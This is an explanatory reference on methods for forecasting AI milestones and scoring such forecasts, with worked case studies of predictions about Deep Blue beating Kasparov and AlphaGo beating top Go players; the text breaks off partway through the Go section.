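# Which forecasting methods would have predicted past AI milestones best

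## Four ways to forecast AI and how to score them

Forecasting artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Attendees at the Dartmouth conference of the 1950s, the founding event of AI research, answered a poll about future progress, according to *Forecasting AI Progress*, a research agenda by Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020). By 2018, the research project AI Impacts had found around 1,300 public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, according to a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers also titled *Forecasting AI Progress*.

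Predictions of human-level AI are hard to check. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, their review of the methods for the research organisation RAND, that human-level AI is a one-time event that had not yet occurred, so nobody had a track record on it. Narrower milestones do have outcomes, and people recorded forecasts for many of them beforehand. The cases in the following sections run from the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997 to forecasts in 2026 about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics.

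Sarma and colleagues sort the quantitative methods into four classes: trend extrapolation and compute-based models, which start from measurements, and expert surveys and crowd forecasts, which start from people's judgement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked specialists which methods deserved priority, and they leaned towards the statistical ones, with judgement as a useful supplement. Only 12 people completed the ratings, and they did so before most of the outcomes in the later cases had occurred.

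### Trend extrapolation

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster fits a line or curve to past measurements and extends it into the future. This requires measurements of the same quantity, recorded in the same way, at several dates. Some trends in computing have stayed regular for decades, the best known being Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The industry itself caused part of that regularity, because the Semiconductor Industry Association used the curve as the baseline for its planning documents, and Gordon Moore called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

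Most data on AI ability over time come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few thousand exam questions and an answer key. Because the tasks stay the same, scores from different years are comparable in principle. But developers work to raise their scores, test questions leak into training data, and firms sometimes tune a system for the test. Sarma and colleagues report that Meta submitted a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LM Arena, a public leaderboard for chatbots, and that this version differed substantially from the one it released. A benchmark trend therefore reflects both ability and the effort spent on that particular test. Extending the trend may still predict the next score well, but it is a much less reliable way to predict what systems can do outside the test.

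The forecaster also has to choose a scale, and this choice can affect the forecast more than the data do. In a made-up example, the best system scores 10% on a benchmark one year and 20% the next. On a linear scale, the score rises by 10 points a year. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, it doubles each year, and three more years of doubling would give an impossible score of 160%. An S-curve avoids this problem because it rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens below a ceiling. The usual S-curve is the logistic curve, in which the odds of a right answer grow by a constant factor each year. A score of 10% means odds of 1 to 9 and a score of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, so the odds grow 2.25-fold a year.

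| Scale | What stays constant | Score two years later | Score three years later | Wait until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 points a year | 40% | 50% | 7 years |
| Logarithmic | doubling every year | 80% | 160% | 2.2 years |
| S-curve | odds times 2.25 a year | 56% | 74% | 4.4 years |

Two measurements are not enough to tell which row is right. More measurements may not help much early on, when scores are low, because an exponential and an S-curve are nearly identical at that stage. More fundamentally, the method assumes that past trends will continue, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

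A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates better systems from worse ones. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues. The ceiling can be below 100% because answer keys contain mistakes. Once a benchmark saturates, new scores give forecasters no information, and a flat line at the top is easy to mistake for a slowdown in AI. An improvement from 96% to 98% halves a system's errors but barely shows on a linear plot.

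### Compute-based models and scaling laws

A compute-based model predicts what AI systems will be able to do, or when, from the amount of computation ("compute") available to train or run them. The modeller projects how much developers will spend on their largest training runs and how much computation a dollar will buy, multiplies the two, and then adjusts for algorithmic progress. If better algorithms reach the same performance with a third of the computation, each unit of computation counts as three. Training computation multiplied by this gain is called effective compute.

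The forecast then depends on how compute translates into capability. Some modellers assume that human-level performance requires as much computing capacity as the human brain is estimated to have. Others fit a curve to the results earlier systems achieved at each level of compute.

The inputs to such a model are more reliable than its estimate of the compute required. Training compute for the leading systems has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues, whereas estimates of the brain's capacity differ by orders of magnitude. The faster compute grows, the less a wrong estimate of the requirement shifts the forecast date. If a modeller sets the requirement a thousand times too high and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the forecast date is three years too late. If effective compute only doubles each year, the same mistake makes the date ten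 years too late.

The best-tested link is a scaling law, an empirical formula that relates a model's error to the resources used to train it. For language models the error is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues documented the pattern in 2020, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues refined it in 2022. In its simplest form the law is L = a × C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. If b = 0.05, for example, doubling the compute multiplies the loss by about 0.97, and a thousandfold increase multiplies it by about 0.71. This power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so a developer can train a few small models and extend the line to a large one, which is trend extrapolation with compute in place of time.

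A forecast of a model's loss does not directly predict what the model can do. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. If accuracy per step rises from 70% to 80% to 90%, the share of solved problems rises from 3% to 11% to 35%. That share seems to take off suddenly, even though accuracy per step rises evenly. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric in this way, a point that Sarma and colleagues take up. This argument favours extrapolation, provided the forecaster has data on a smooth measure such as accuracy per step.

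### Expert surveys

An expert survey asks AI researchers or other specialists for dates or probabilities, and its organisers usually report the median answer. It needs informed respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* argues for surveys on the grounds that some aspects of progress are difficult to quantify, so a forecaster who wants to cover them has to ask people. Researchers also know their own field's obstacles first-hand, and a large sample shows the spread of opinion as well as the median.

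Answers depend heavily on the question, however. In a 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance of "full automation of labor" only by 2116. It is hard to explain a 69-year gap by the difference in meaning alone. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question without changing the definition can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

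AI researchers know AI, but few have practiced forecasting with feedback. People who choose the field may also be more optimistic about it than others. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of AI timelines and could not distinguish the experts' predictions from the non-experts'. The predictions tended to place human-level AI about 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were made. The sample is small and consists mostly of informal remarks about a vague target, so it is weak evidence about how a modern survey performs on a precise question.

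### Crowd forecasts

A crowd forecast pools the forecasts of many people, who need an incentive to be accurate, such as money, a prize or a place on a leaderboard.

The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets* (2026) defines a prediction market as an exchange for event contracts, which pay out if a specific event occurs. A contract usually costs between $0.01 and $0.99 and pays $1 if the event occurs, so a price of $0.30 implies a 30% chance (AIBM, 2026). A trader who thinks the chance is 40% expects to gain $0.10 on each contract at that price, so they buy, which pushes the price up. Kalshi and Polymarket run the largest such exchanges, while Manifold users bet play money.

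A contract's price is a less reliable guide to probability when the payout is years away. Suppose a contract will pay $1 in ten years, the exchange pays no interest, and a trader can earn 4% a year elsewhere. Even if the payout is certain, the contract is worth only 68 cents today. When trading is thin, one rich participant can also move the price. Much of the trading is on subjects other than AI. The Congressional Research Service estimated that sports made up roughly 87% of the $39.7 billion traded on Kalshi in the year to February 2026, and 38% of the $36.2 billion traded on Polymarket.

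Metaculus is a forecasting platform where users don't bet. They enter probabilities directly, and the site publishes the median, with more weight on recent forecasts, as its Community Prediction. If three people give 80%, 60% and 20%, the median is 60%, while the mean is 53%. Some questions ask for a yes or no. Others ask for a number or a date, and users enter a whole probability distribution. Each question has a written rule that administrators use to resolve it, which means declaring its answer. They follow the text of the rule even when it differs from what people thought the question meant. If the rule doesn't cover what happened, they annul the question and score nobody.

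Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* reports that when the Community Prediction gives events a 70% chance, they happen about 70% of the time. That result covers the full range of Metaculus questions, many of them short-term and on subjects such as elections. It may not hold for AI, where a whole crowd can share the same wrong picture.

Tournaments use prizes and rankings, and some recruit superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts across many subjects. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the political scientist Philip Tetlock co-founded as part of a US intelligence research agency's forecasting programme. Superforecasters are usually not AI specialists, and their records come mostly from questions that resolved within months or a few years. Sempere, a forecaster himself, takes this second limit seriously in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for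 making sense of AI*. The habit of expecting things to change more slowly than they seem to may produce good forecasts over six months and bad ones over ten years. Forecasts also depend on which forecasters are selected. Sempere's group, Samotsvety, expected far more change from AI than the superforecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute picked for a tournament on existential risk.

### How far the four overlap

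The classes overlap. Sempere calls trend extrapolation a pillar of Tetlock-style forecasting, so a tournament median may largely reflect several people's informal extrapolations, adjusted towards caution. Survey respondents and market traders look at the same published graphs. Compute-based models extrapolate spending and chip prices.

Four forecasts that agree because they all rely on one graph are closer to one forecast than to four independent ones. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI, and they treat the consistency across "independent methods" as strengthening the evidence. But the methods are less independent than that. Elsewhere in the same review, they acknowledge that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can correlate their errors.

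### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the standard measure for probability forecasts on yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. If an event happened, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 on that question, and one who gave it 60% scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. Answering 50% to every question always gives a score of 0.25.

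Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p. The term p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the event is, and no forecaster can reduce it. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.01 for something 99% certain. Two Brier scores are therefore comparable only if they cover the same questions. Metaculus gives 0.108 for its Community Prediction on questions that resolved in 2021, and 0.107 for a more elaborate weighted forecast that it retired in November 2024. Both scores cover the same questions, and the difference between them is negligible.

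Any method also needs a baseline for comparison, usually the no-change forecast, which predicts that the latest known value will stay the same. This forecast is hard to beat over short periods, but Sempere warns that it "might do well, until it doesn't". A long run of quiet years reveals very little about who understands the risk of a catastrophe. If the yearly risk is 2%, a forecaster who always says 2% will score slightly worse through 49 quiet years than one who always says 0%. If the catastrophe comes in year 50, their summed scores are 0.98 and 1.00, where lower is better, so the forecaster who was right about the risk moves ahead only then, and only slightly.

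Many AI forecasts are numbers or dates, which the Brier score can't score directly. The next two measures are this reference's own, not standard ones. The share of gain forecast is the forecast minus the starting value, divided by the outcome minus the starting value. With a start of 20, a forecast of 40 and an outcome of 80, it is 20/60, or 0.33. A share of 1 means the forecast was exact. Between 0 and 1, the forecast change was in the right direction but too small. Above 1 it was too large, and below 0 it was in the wrong direction. A no-change forecast always gets 0. If the invented benchmark above had reached 80% after two years, the share would be 0.33 for the linear forecast, 0.60 for the S-curve and 1 for the logarithmic line.

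The waiting-time ratio is the wait a forecast implied divided by the actual wait. A ten-year forecast for something that took two years gives a ratio of 5. A ratio above 1 means the event came sooner than forecast.

Both ratios mislead when the actual gain or wait is small. If a score starts at 70 and ends at 71, a forecast of 74 has a share of 4, although it misses by only three points. If a milestone arrives after one month, a forecast of one year has a ratio of 12, whereas a forecast of 40 years for a 20-year wait has a ratio of only 2 despite missing by 20 years. The share of gain also cannot reveal overconfidence near a benchmark's ceiling. If a score starts at 90 and ends at 98, even a forecast of 100 has a share of only 1.25. Ratios therefore need to be reported alongside the raw miss in points or years.

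The waiting-time ratio also reduces a forecaster's probability distribution to its median. If the chance of the event is the same every year, a ten-year median implies a 13% chance that it happens within two years. A forecaster with that median would be surprised if the event happened after two years, but less than the ratio of 5 suggests.

### Looking back fairly

Anyone who scores old forecasts already knows the answers, which can bias the scores. Three rules limit this bias: use only data that were public on the forecast date, keep recorded forecasts separate from reconstructed ones, and include forecasts that predicted milestones too early.

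The first is harder than it sounds because the record itself changes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the energy company Enron, which drastically restated several years of earnings in 2002. Many databases no longer hold the original figures, so someone testing a 2001 forecast can use 2002 data without noticing. The paper also describes a search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020. Pages about US politics ranked high in the results, a connection that only makes sense after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Benchmark records carry similar risks when developers retest old models or correct answer keys.

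A recorded forecast is published before the outcome, while a reconstructed forecast is computed afterwards from the data available at the time. Reconstruction is often the only way to learn what a trend line would have predicted, but the person doing it chooses the series, starting year and scale already knowing which choices will produce an accurate forecast. With the invented benchmark, the logarithmic scale looks like the obvious choice once we know the outcome was 80%, but beforehand it was one of three reasonable options.

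The choice of questions can also give away the answers. Paleka and colleagues examined tests that ask language models questions that have already been resolved. If such a test, built in 2025, includes a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, the answer must be no, because a yes could not have come before 2026. In one published set, at least 3.8% of the questions were about events that resolved early, so answering them took no forecasting. Another team wrote its questions afterwards from news reports, which favour events that happened, and even weak classifiers got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right.

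Psychologists call the human version hindsight bias. In experiments Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how an episode had ended rated that ending as more likely, and were largely unaware that the knowledge had influenced them. The replication record is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures. The two failures are worded so similarly that they may be one Brazilian study entered twice. Even without hindsight bias, there would be reason to separate the two kinds of forecast, because free choice of scale and data is enough to spoil a reconstruction.

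Choosing which forecasts to score based on what happened is the most damaging mistake in a history of milestones. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. The "ideal" forecaster knew the predictable part exactly, and the "extremist" always added 2.5 to that forecast. Over all outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Over only the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) generalises the point. Sorting forecasts by outcome makes well-calibrated forecasts look too timid, even with no intent to favour any forecaster.

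Famous AI milestones are such a selection, because breakthroughs that failed to arrive don't become famous. A forecaster who gives every proposed milestone a 90% chance gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01 on ten that happened. Including ten that did not happen raises the score to 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Lerch and colleagues' remedy is to group cases by what forecasters predicted instead of by what occurred, which requires finding the confident predictions that failed. The waiting-time ratio can score these too. If someone forecast an event in five years and eight have passed without it, the ratio is already below 0.63, and that upper limit falls every year the event doesn't happen.

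## Deep Blue, 1997: when a computer would beat the world chess champion

In May 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in a six-game match in New York, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes the goal as winning a whole match with games no faster than three minutes a move, because computers beat grandmasters much more easily in faster games.

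The date still depends on what counts as beating the champion. Kasparov lost one game to an earlier version of Deep Blue in February 1996, though he won that match. Levy (1997), a chess master's review of two decades of predictions, ranked Deep Blue only among the world's top four players, a weaker claim than that it had overtaken Kasparov. The ratios below use 1997.

### Elo ratings

Chess ratings measured the strength of people and programs in the same way. Arpad Elo, a physicist, designed the system for the US Chess Federation, and the world federation adopted it around 1970. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is 0.64 for a gap of 100 points, 0.76 for 200 and 0.91 for 400. After a game, the federation adds K × (actual score − expected score) to each player's rating, where K is a constant such as 16 or 32.

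Chess programs that entered ordinary tournaments earned ratings by the same rule as human players. By the summer of 1990, Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, had a US rating of 2552. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), written by Deep Thought's builders, placed that in the bottom half of the grandmaster range and put the average tournament player at about 1500. A forecaster could therefore plot the rating of each year's best program against the champion's rating and see the gap. The scale also had no maximum score that would flatten the curve.

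### The recorded forecasts

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made the first famous forecast in a 1957 speech, published in 1958. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* quotes their prediction that a digital computer would be "the world's chess champion" within a decade, provided the rules let it compete. They had little evidence for this, since the chess program they were developing with Cliff Shaw needed more than an hour per move, according to Dr. Dobb's. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes one reader of their papers who laughed at the forecast because he "knew too much about chess". Simon later noted that he was off by a factor of four, according to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*.

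The next forecast came in August 1968, at a party in Edinburgh where David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, beat the AI researcher John McCarthy in a friendly game. McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 against it, and their host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side (Levy and Newborn, *The Levy Bet*, 1982). Levy later recalled that £500 was more than half his yearly salary (Computer History Museum, *Oral History of David Levy*, 2006). Seymour Papert of MIT wanted to bet that a program would win within five years, but Levy talked him into ten. Ed Kozdrowicki, a chess programmer, also joined the bet. Around 1974 Michie doubled his stake and added a side bet that the winning program would be partly his own, which brought the total to £1,250.

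Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7 by 4.5 to 1.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*. He lost 4–0 to Deep Thought in December 1989 (Thompson, 1990, in *ComputerChess History*). The four people who bet against him knew AI well and had their own money at risk, but they still expected a computer to beat him in less than half the time it took.

In 1986 Levy extrapolated programs' ratings from 1967 to 1985 and got 1994 as the year a computer would reach world champion level. In 1989, at the computer world championship in Edmonton, 43 computer scientists and strong players answered a poll on when a program would be able to defeat the champion. The mean answer was 2005, leaving out those who said never, and the median appeared to be 2000. Hsu said 1994, and Levy said 2014, twenty years later than his 1986 extrapolation. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and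 Whitley 1993), an internet discussion, relays both the extrapolation and the poll results from a 1991 book by Levy and Monty Newborn.

Kasparov was more dismissive than most of the poll's respondents. In January 1988 a journalist asked him whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way". Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later.

Three forecasts from 1990 were more aggressive. Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) reports that Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery expected a computer champion within four years. Hsu and colleagues wrote that their next machine might win "perhaps as soon as 1992". The date forecast in Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Intelligent Machines* is less clear. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* says the book predicted a computer victory by 1998, but in one of its chapters, *Our Concept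 of Ourselves*, Kurzweil allows one or two decades.

| Forecast | Basis | Made | Date forecast | Miss | Waiting-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | judgement | 1957 | 1967 | 30 years early | 0.25 |
| McCarthy, on beating Levy (happened in 1989) | judgement | 1968 | 1978 | 11 years early | 0.48 |
| Levy's graph | trend extrapolation | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years early | 0.73 |
| Edmonton poll, median | expert survey | 1989 | 2000 | 3 years late | 1.4 |
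| Edmonton poll, mean | expert survey | 1989 | 2005 | 8 years late | 2.0 |
| Adams | judgement | 1990 | 1994 | 3 years early | 0.57 |
| Deep Thought's builders | compute-based model | 1990 | 1992 | 5 years early | 0.29 |
| Kurzweil, as the press reported it | trend extrapolation | 1990 | 1998 | 1 year late | 1.1 |
| Robert Hyatt | judgement | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 13–23 years late | 4.3–6.8 |

Hyatt's forecast, in the last row, is the most instructive miss. He had written Cray Blitz, the computer world champion of 1983 and 1986, and in the 1989 poll he had answered 2000. By March 1993 he thought the goal was further off, because after years of work his program still couldn't judge whether an isolated passed pawn (one with no friendly pawns beside it and no enemy pawns in its way) would win the game or be captured. He described the obstacle accurately, but he expected programs to need much better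 chess knowledge before they could beat Kasparov. Four years later, Deep Blue beat Kasparov by being much faster.

Chess players always tended to predict later dates than AI researchers did. They were right to do so in 1957 and 1968, when programs were weak, but wrong by 1989. Programs' ratings had risen a great deal in between, so the players' skepticism looks more like a fixed attitude than a response to the evidence.

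### From faster hardware to stronger play

A chess program looks ahead by listing its possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on, then scoring the positions at the end. A move by one player is called a ply. According to Hsu and colleagues, each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about 38, or by about six if the program skips lines that cannot change its choice. With this skipping, a computer six times as fast can search about one ply deeper in the same time.

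In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories measured how much each extra ply of search improved his chess program, Belle, by having it play twenty-game matches against a copy that searched one ply deeper. Over searches of three to nine plies, the gain was roughly 200 rating points a ply. In a second experiment, the gains matched a predicted 250 points a ply between four and six plies but were smaller than predicted at greater depths. Other teams repeated the test with their own programs, and the deeper searcher scored between 70% and 80%, equivalent to a gain of about 150 to 240 points under the Elo formula.

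These experiments may overstate how much an extra ply helps against human grandmasters, whose strengths differ from a program's. The two copies have the same chess knowledge and blind spots, so the copy that searches deeper finds nearly everything the other finds and more.

Hsu and colleagues based their 1990 forecast on this relation. Their next machine was meant to search a billion positions a second, over a thousand times as many as Deep Thought. A thousandfold speed-up adds log(1000)/log(6), or 3.9 plies, which at 200 points each is worth about 770 points. Adding this to Deep Thought's recent performance of about 2600 gives about 3400, which they said was 500 points above Kasparov's record.

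With a 500-point rating gap, Kasparov would score about 5%. Pierre Nolot, a French commentator, objected that if the builders believed the 3400 figure, they should have written that the machine would destroy Kasparov, not merely threaten him. Alliot (1990) translated his remarks in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*. Hsu replied in the same discussion that the figure came from "simple minded extrapolation" and that the team had reservations about it.

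The reservations were justified. Deep Blue in 1997 searched up to about 200 million positions a second, about 270 times as many as Deep Thought. That speedup allows a search 3.1 plies deeper, which adds 620 rating points under the 200-point rule, enough for an expected score of 86% against Kasparov. Deep Blue scored 58%, equivalent to an advantage of about 60 points. Six games are too few to measure the shortfall well, but the shortfall fits the results of 24,000 later self-play games by a stronger program, in which the gain per ply shrank with depth.

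So the builders' forecast was wrong because the hardware came five years late and at a fifth of the planned speed, and because that speed added less playing strength than they had assumed.

### Fitting the line afterwards

The prediction below, from a straight line through the ratings, was reconstructed with the answer known, so it deserves less credit than any row in the table above.

Hsu and colleagues give four ratings. MIT's Mac Hack reached the average tournament level (about 1500) around 1966, the Northwestern University program passed 2000 in 1979, Belle passed 2200 in 1983, and Deep Thought stood at 2552 in 1990. ChessBase gives roughly 1400 for the best programs of 1970, and Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998) gives 800 for 1956. An ordinary least-squares line through all six ratings rises by 50 points a year.

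Hsu and colleagues imply a rating of about 2900 for Kasparov, while other writers of the time gave 2800, probably because US ratings ran higher than the world federation's. Deep Thought's rating was American, so the comparable figure for Kasparov is 2900.

| First rating in the fit | Points gained per year | Line reaches 2900 | Line reaches 2800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 50 | 1997.0 | 1995.0 |
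| 1966 | 48 | 1997.6 | 1995.5 |
| 1970 | 58 | 1995.5 | 1993.7 |
| 1979 | 50 | 1996.9 | 1994.9 |

The match took place at 1997.4 in decimal years. Changing the starting year moves the forecast date by about two years, and changing the champion's rating moves it by about two more. Starting in 1970 gives the worst forecast because that year's rating is below Mac Hack's 1966 rating, and a low first point makes the line steeper. The 1956 and 1970 ratings are later estimates that a forecaster in 1990 may not have had. The forecast date is still within four years of the match in every version. Measured from October 1990, the ratios of predicted to actual waiting time range from 0.44 to 1.03.

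Dropping Deep Thought changes the forecast little. A line fitted to only the ratings from 1966 to 1983 reaches 2900 in 1998.6. But a forecaster in 1983 would have had to guess the 2900 figure, since Kasparov did not become champion until 1985.

The line stayed straight because hardware improved at a steady exponential rate. If each extra ply adds 200 points and requires searching six times as many positions, gaining 50 points a year requires searching about 1.6 times as many positions each year. That is a doubling roughly every 19 months, close to the pace of hardware at the time. Moravec's figures give a similar result. He counts a ten-millionfold increase over about forty years in the move sequences that machines could explore. That equals nine plies, or 1,800 points, and his chart rises by 1,900. Better software must have contributed too, and it may have hidden the shrinking gain per ply.

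### Simon and Newell's miss and Kurzweil's hit

Simon and Newell had no trend to extrapolate, because the first full chess program appeared only in 1958 and Elo's scale was not yet in use. To get from Moravec's figure of 800 to a champion's level in ten years, programs would have had to gain about 200 points a year, four times their actual rate. McCarthy had little more to go on in 1968, when Mac Hack was practically the only data point. Levy was rated about 2380, so for McCarthy to win his bet, programs had to gain nearly 90 points a year.

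They also misjudged where strength would come from. Simon told his audience in 1957 that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create", a passage that Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes. If research on imitating human thought was about to succeed, the speed of computers hardly mattered. In the event, according to Hsu and colleagues, the programmers who tried to imitate human play lost the lead in the 1970s to those who pursued deeper search, and search improved at a rate anyone could measure. (Kurzweil noted in 1992 that search alone did not produce strong play in the board game Go.)

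Kurzweil had both the trend in chess programs' ratings and an explanation for it. *A Formula for Intelligence* (Kurzweil, 1992) gives programs a steady gain of 45 points a year and a current rating of about 2600, against 2800 for the champion. Dividing the 200-point gap by 45 gives 4.4 years, or early 1997, though he wrote only that it was "a matter of a few years". His 2600 was probably on the American scale and his 2800 on the international one. Raising the champion's rating to 2900 to correct for this moves the date to 1999.

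His method explains why he came within a few years of the right date, but coming within one year took some luck. Deep Blue won by one game, and if Kasparov had tied the match, there might not have been another for years. Levy had used the same method in 1986 and predicted 1994.

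## AlphaGo, 2016: when a computer would beat the best Go players

In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, four games to one in Seoul, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built the program. Lee had won 18 international titles, but Ke Jie topped the world rankings when AlphaGo beat him in May 2017, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. The ratios below use the Lee match. Using the Ke match would add 14 months to the actual wait, which matters only for forecasts made shortly before the matches.

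AlphaGo beat a professional, the European champion Fan Hui, five games to none in October 2015. DeepMind kept the result private until 27 January 2016, so for three months people were forecasting an event that had already happened.

### Why chess-style search failed in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more territory wins. In *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* (IEEE Spectrum, July 2014), the programmers Jonathan Schaeffer, Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto explained why the approach that worked for chess did not work for Go. A Go player can have more than 250 possible moves on each turn, against roughly 40 in chess, and a game lasts about 350 moves instead of 50.

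Scoring the positions at the end of the search was a worse problem. A chess program gets a usable score by adding up the values of the pieces. In Go, a group of stones is worth something only if the opponent can't eventually capture it, and checking that takes another search.

Faster computers barely helped Go programs. From 1987 to 2001, the Ing Foundation of Taiwan offered over a million US dollars for a program that could beat trainee professionals without a handicap. A handicap gives the weaker player extra stones at the start, each worth about one amateur rank. According to the history on computer-go.info, programs won only the smaller prizes for handicaps of 11 stones or more.

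In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári published a version of Monte Carlo tree search that worked well for Go, and a French team was developing a closely related one. From a given position, the program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, records who won, and repeats this many thousands of times, so it never has to score an unfinished position. If random games after move A end in a win 73% of the time and those after move B only 54%, A looks better. The program adds the win counts to a growing tree of moves. It runs most of its later simulations on branches with high win rates, and some on branches it has hardly tried. It then plays the move with the most wins, because 65,000 wins in 100,000 games is stronger evidence than 7 in 10.

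More computation now meant more simulations and stronger play, so Moore's law began to help Go programmers.

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks, which Marie-Liesse Cauwet and Olivier Teytaud describe in CNRS News' *Human vs Machine*. One network learned to choose moves by imitating 30 million moves from expert games, then improved by playing against itself. The other learned from those self-play games to recognise good positions, which gave Go programs the scoring function they had lacked. In a mailing-list post, *Game Over* (Coulom, 2016), Rémi Coulom, the author of the leading program Crazy Stone, called this second network the most original idea in the AlphaGo paper.

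### Forecasts before the Fan Hui result

Two months after Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the New York Times suggested that computers might need a hundred years or more to beat humans at Go (quoted in Wei, *Notch one more for computers*). Players of the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, were much closer. In August 1997 they gave about a 60% chance that a computer would be Go champion before 2020 (Finney 1997, *Computers and games*). That implies a median date of 2014 if the yearly chance was constant, or between 2014 and 2020 if it rose over time.

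Also in 1997, Darren Cook asked Go programmers and others when a program would reach 1 dan, a strong amateur level. John Tromp, a researcher who played at about that level, thought the answers were too optimistic and offered to bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. Cook accepted. In *The Shodan Go Bet* (shapenaji, 2010), a forum poll held before the deciding match, 22 of 36 voters backed Tromp and seven backed the computer.

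Tromp beat the program Many Faces of Go 4–0 in December 2010, then lost 3–1 to a stronger program, Zen, in January 2012, according to *Computers are very good at the game of Go*. He won the bet partly because Zen's author kept it out of the 2010 match. Zen had reached 3 dan on KGS, an online Go server, in 2009, and should have been able to beat him.

David Levy, who had won his own bet about computer chess, wrote in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play* that since 1994 he had been telling people it would take until about 2035 for a computer to beat the best Go players. He wrote this a month before the Lee match and already conceded that he was wrong. He may be misremembering the dates, because in the same article he recalls forecasting 1997 for chess, which matches neither his 1986 forecast nor his 1989 one.

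In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year and that, if this continued, they might beat the world champion in about a decade. The same year, Schaeffer thought it plausible that a computer would soon beat the top players, but he gave no date. Ten years earlier, he had not expected this to happen in his lifetime.

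| Forecast | Basis | Made | Date forecast | Miss | Waiting-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | judgement | 1997 | 2097 or later | at least 81 years late | 5.4 or more |
| Foresight Exchange, median | crowd forecast | 1997 | 2014–2020 | 2 years early to 4 late | 0.9–1.2 |
| Cook, on beating Tromp (happened in 2012) | judgement | 1997 | by the end of 2010 | at least 1 year early | 0.93 or less |
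| Levy | judgement | from 1994 | about 2035 | 19 years late | 1.8 or more |
| Hsu | compute-based model | 2007 | by 2017 | up to 1.6 years late | 1.2 or less |
| Bostrom | trend extrapolation | 2014 | about 2024 | 8 years late | 5.9 |

### Hsu's argument from hardware

In *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007), Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, wrote that he believed engineers could build a Go machine of world-champion level within ten years using Deep Blue's method of searching nearly everything. He supported the forecast with calculations.

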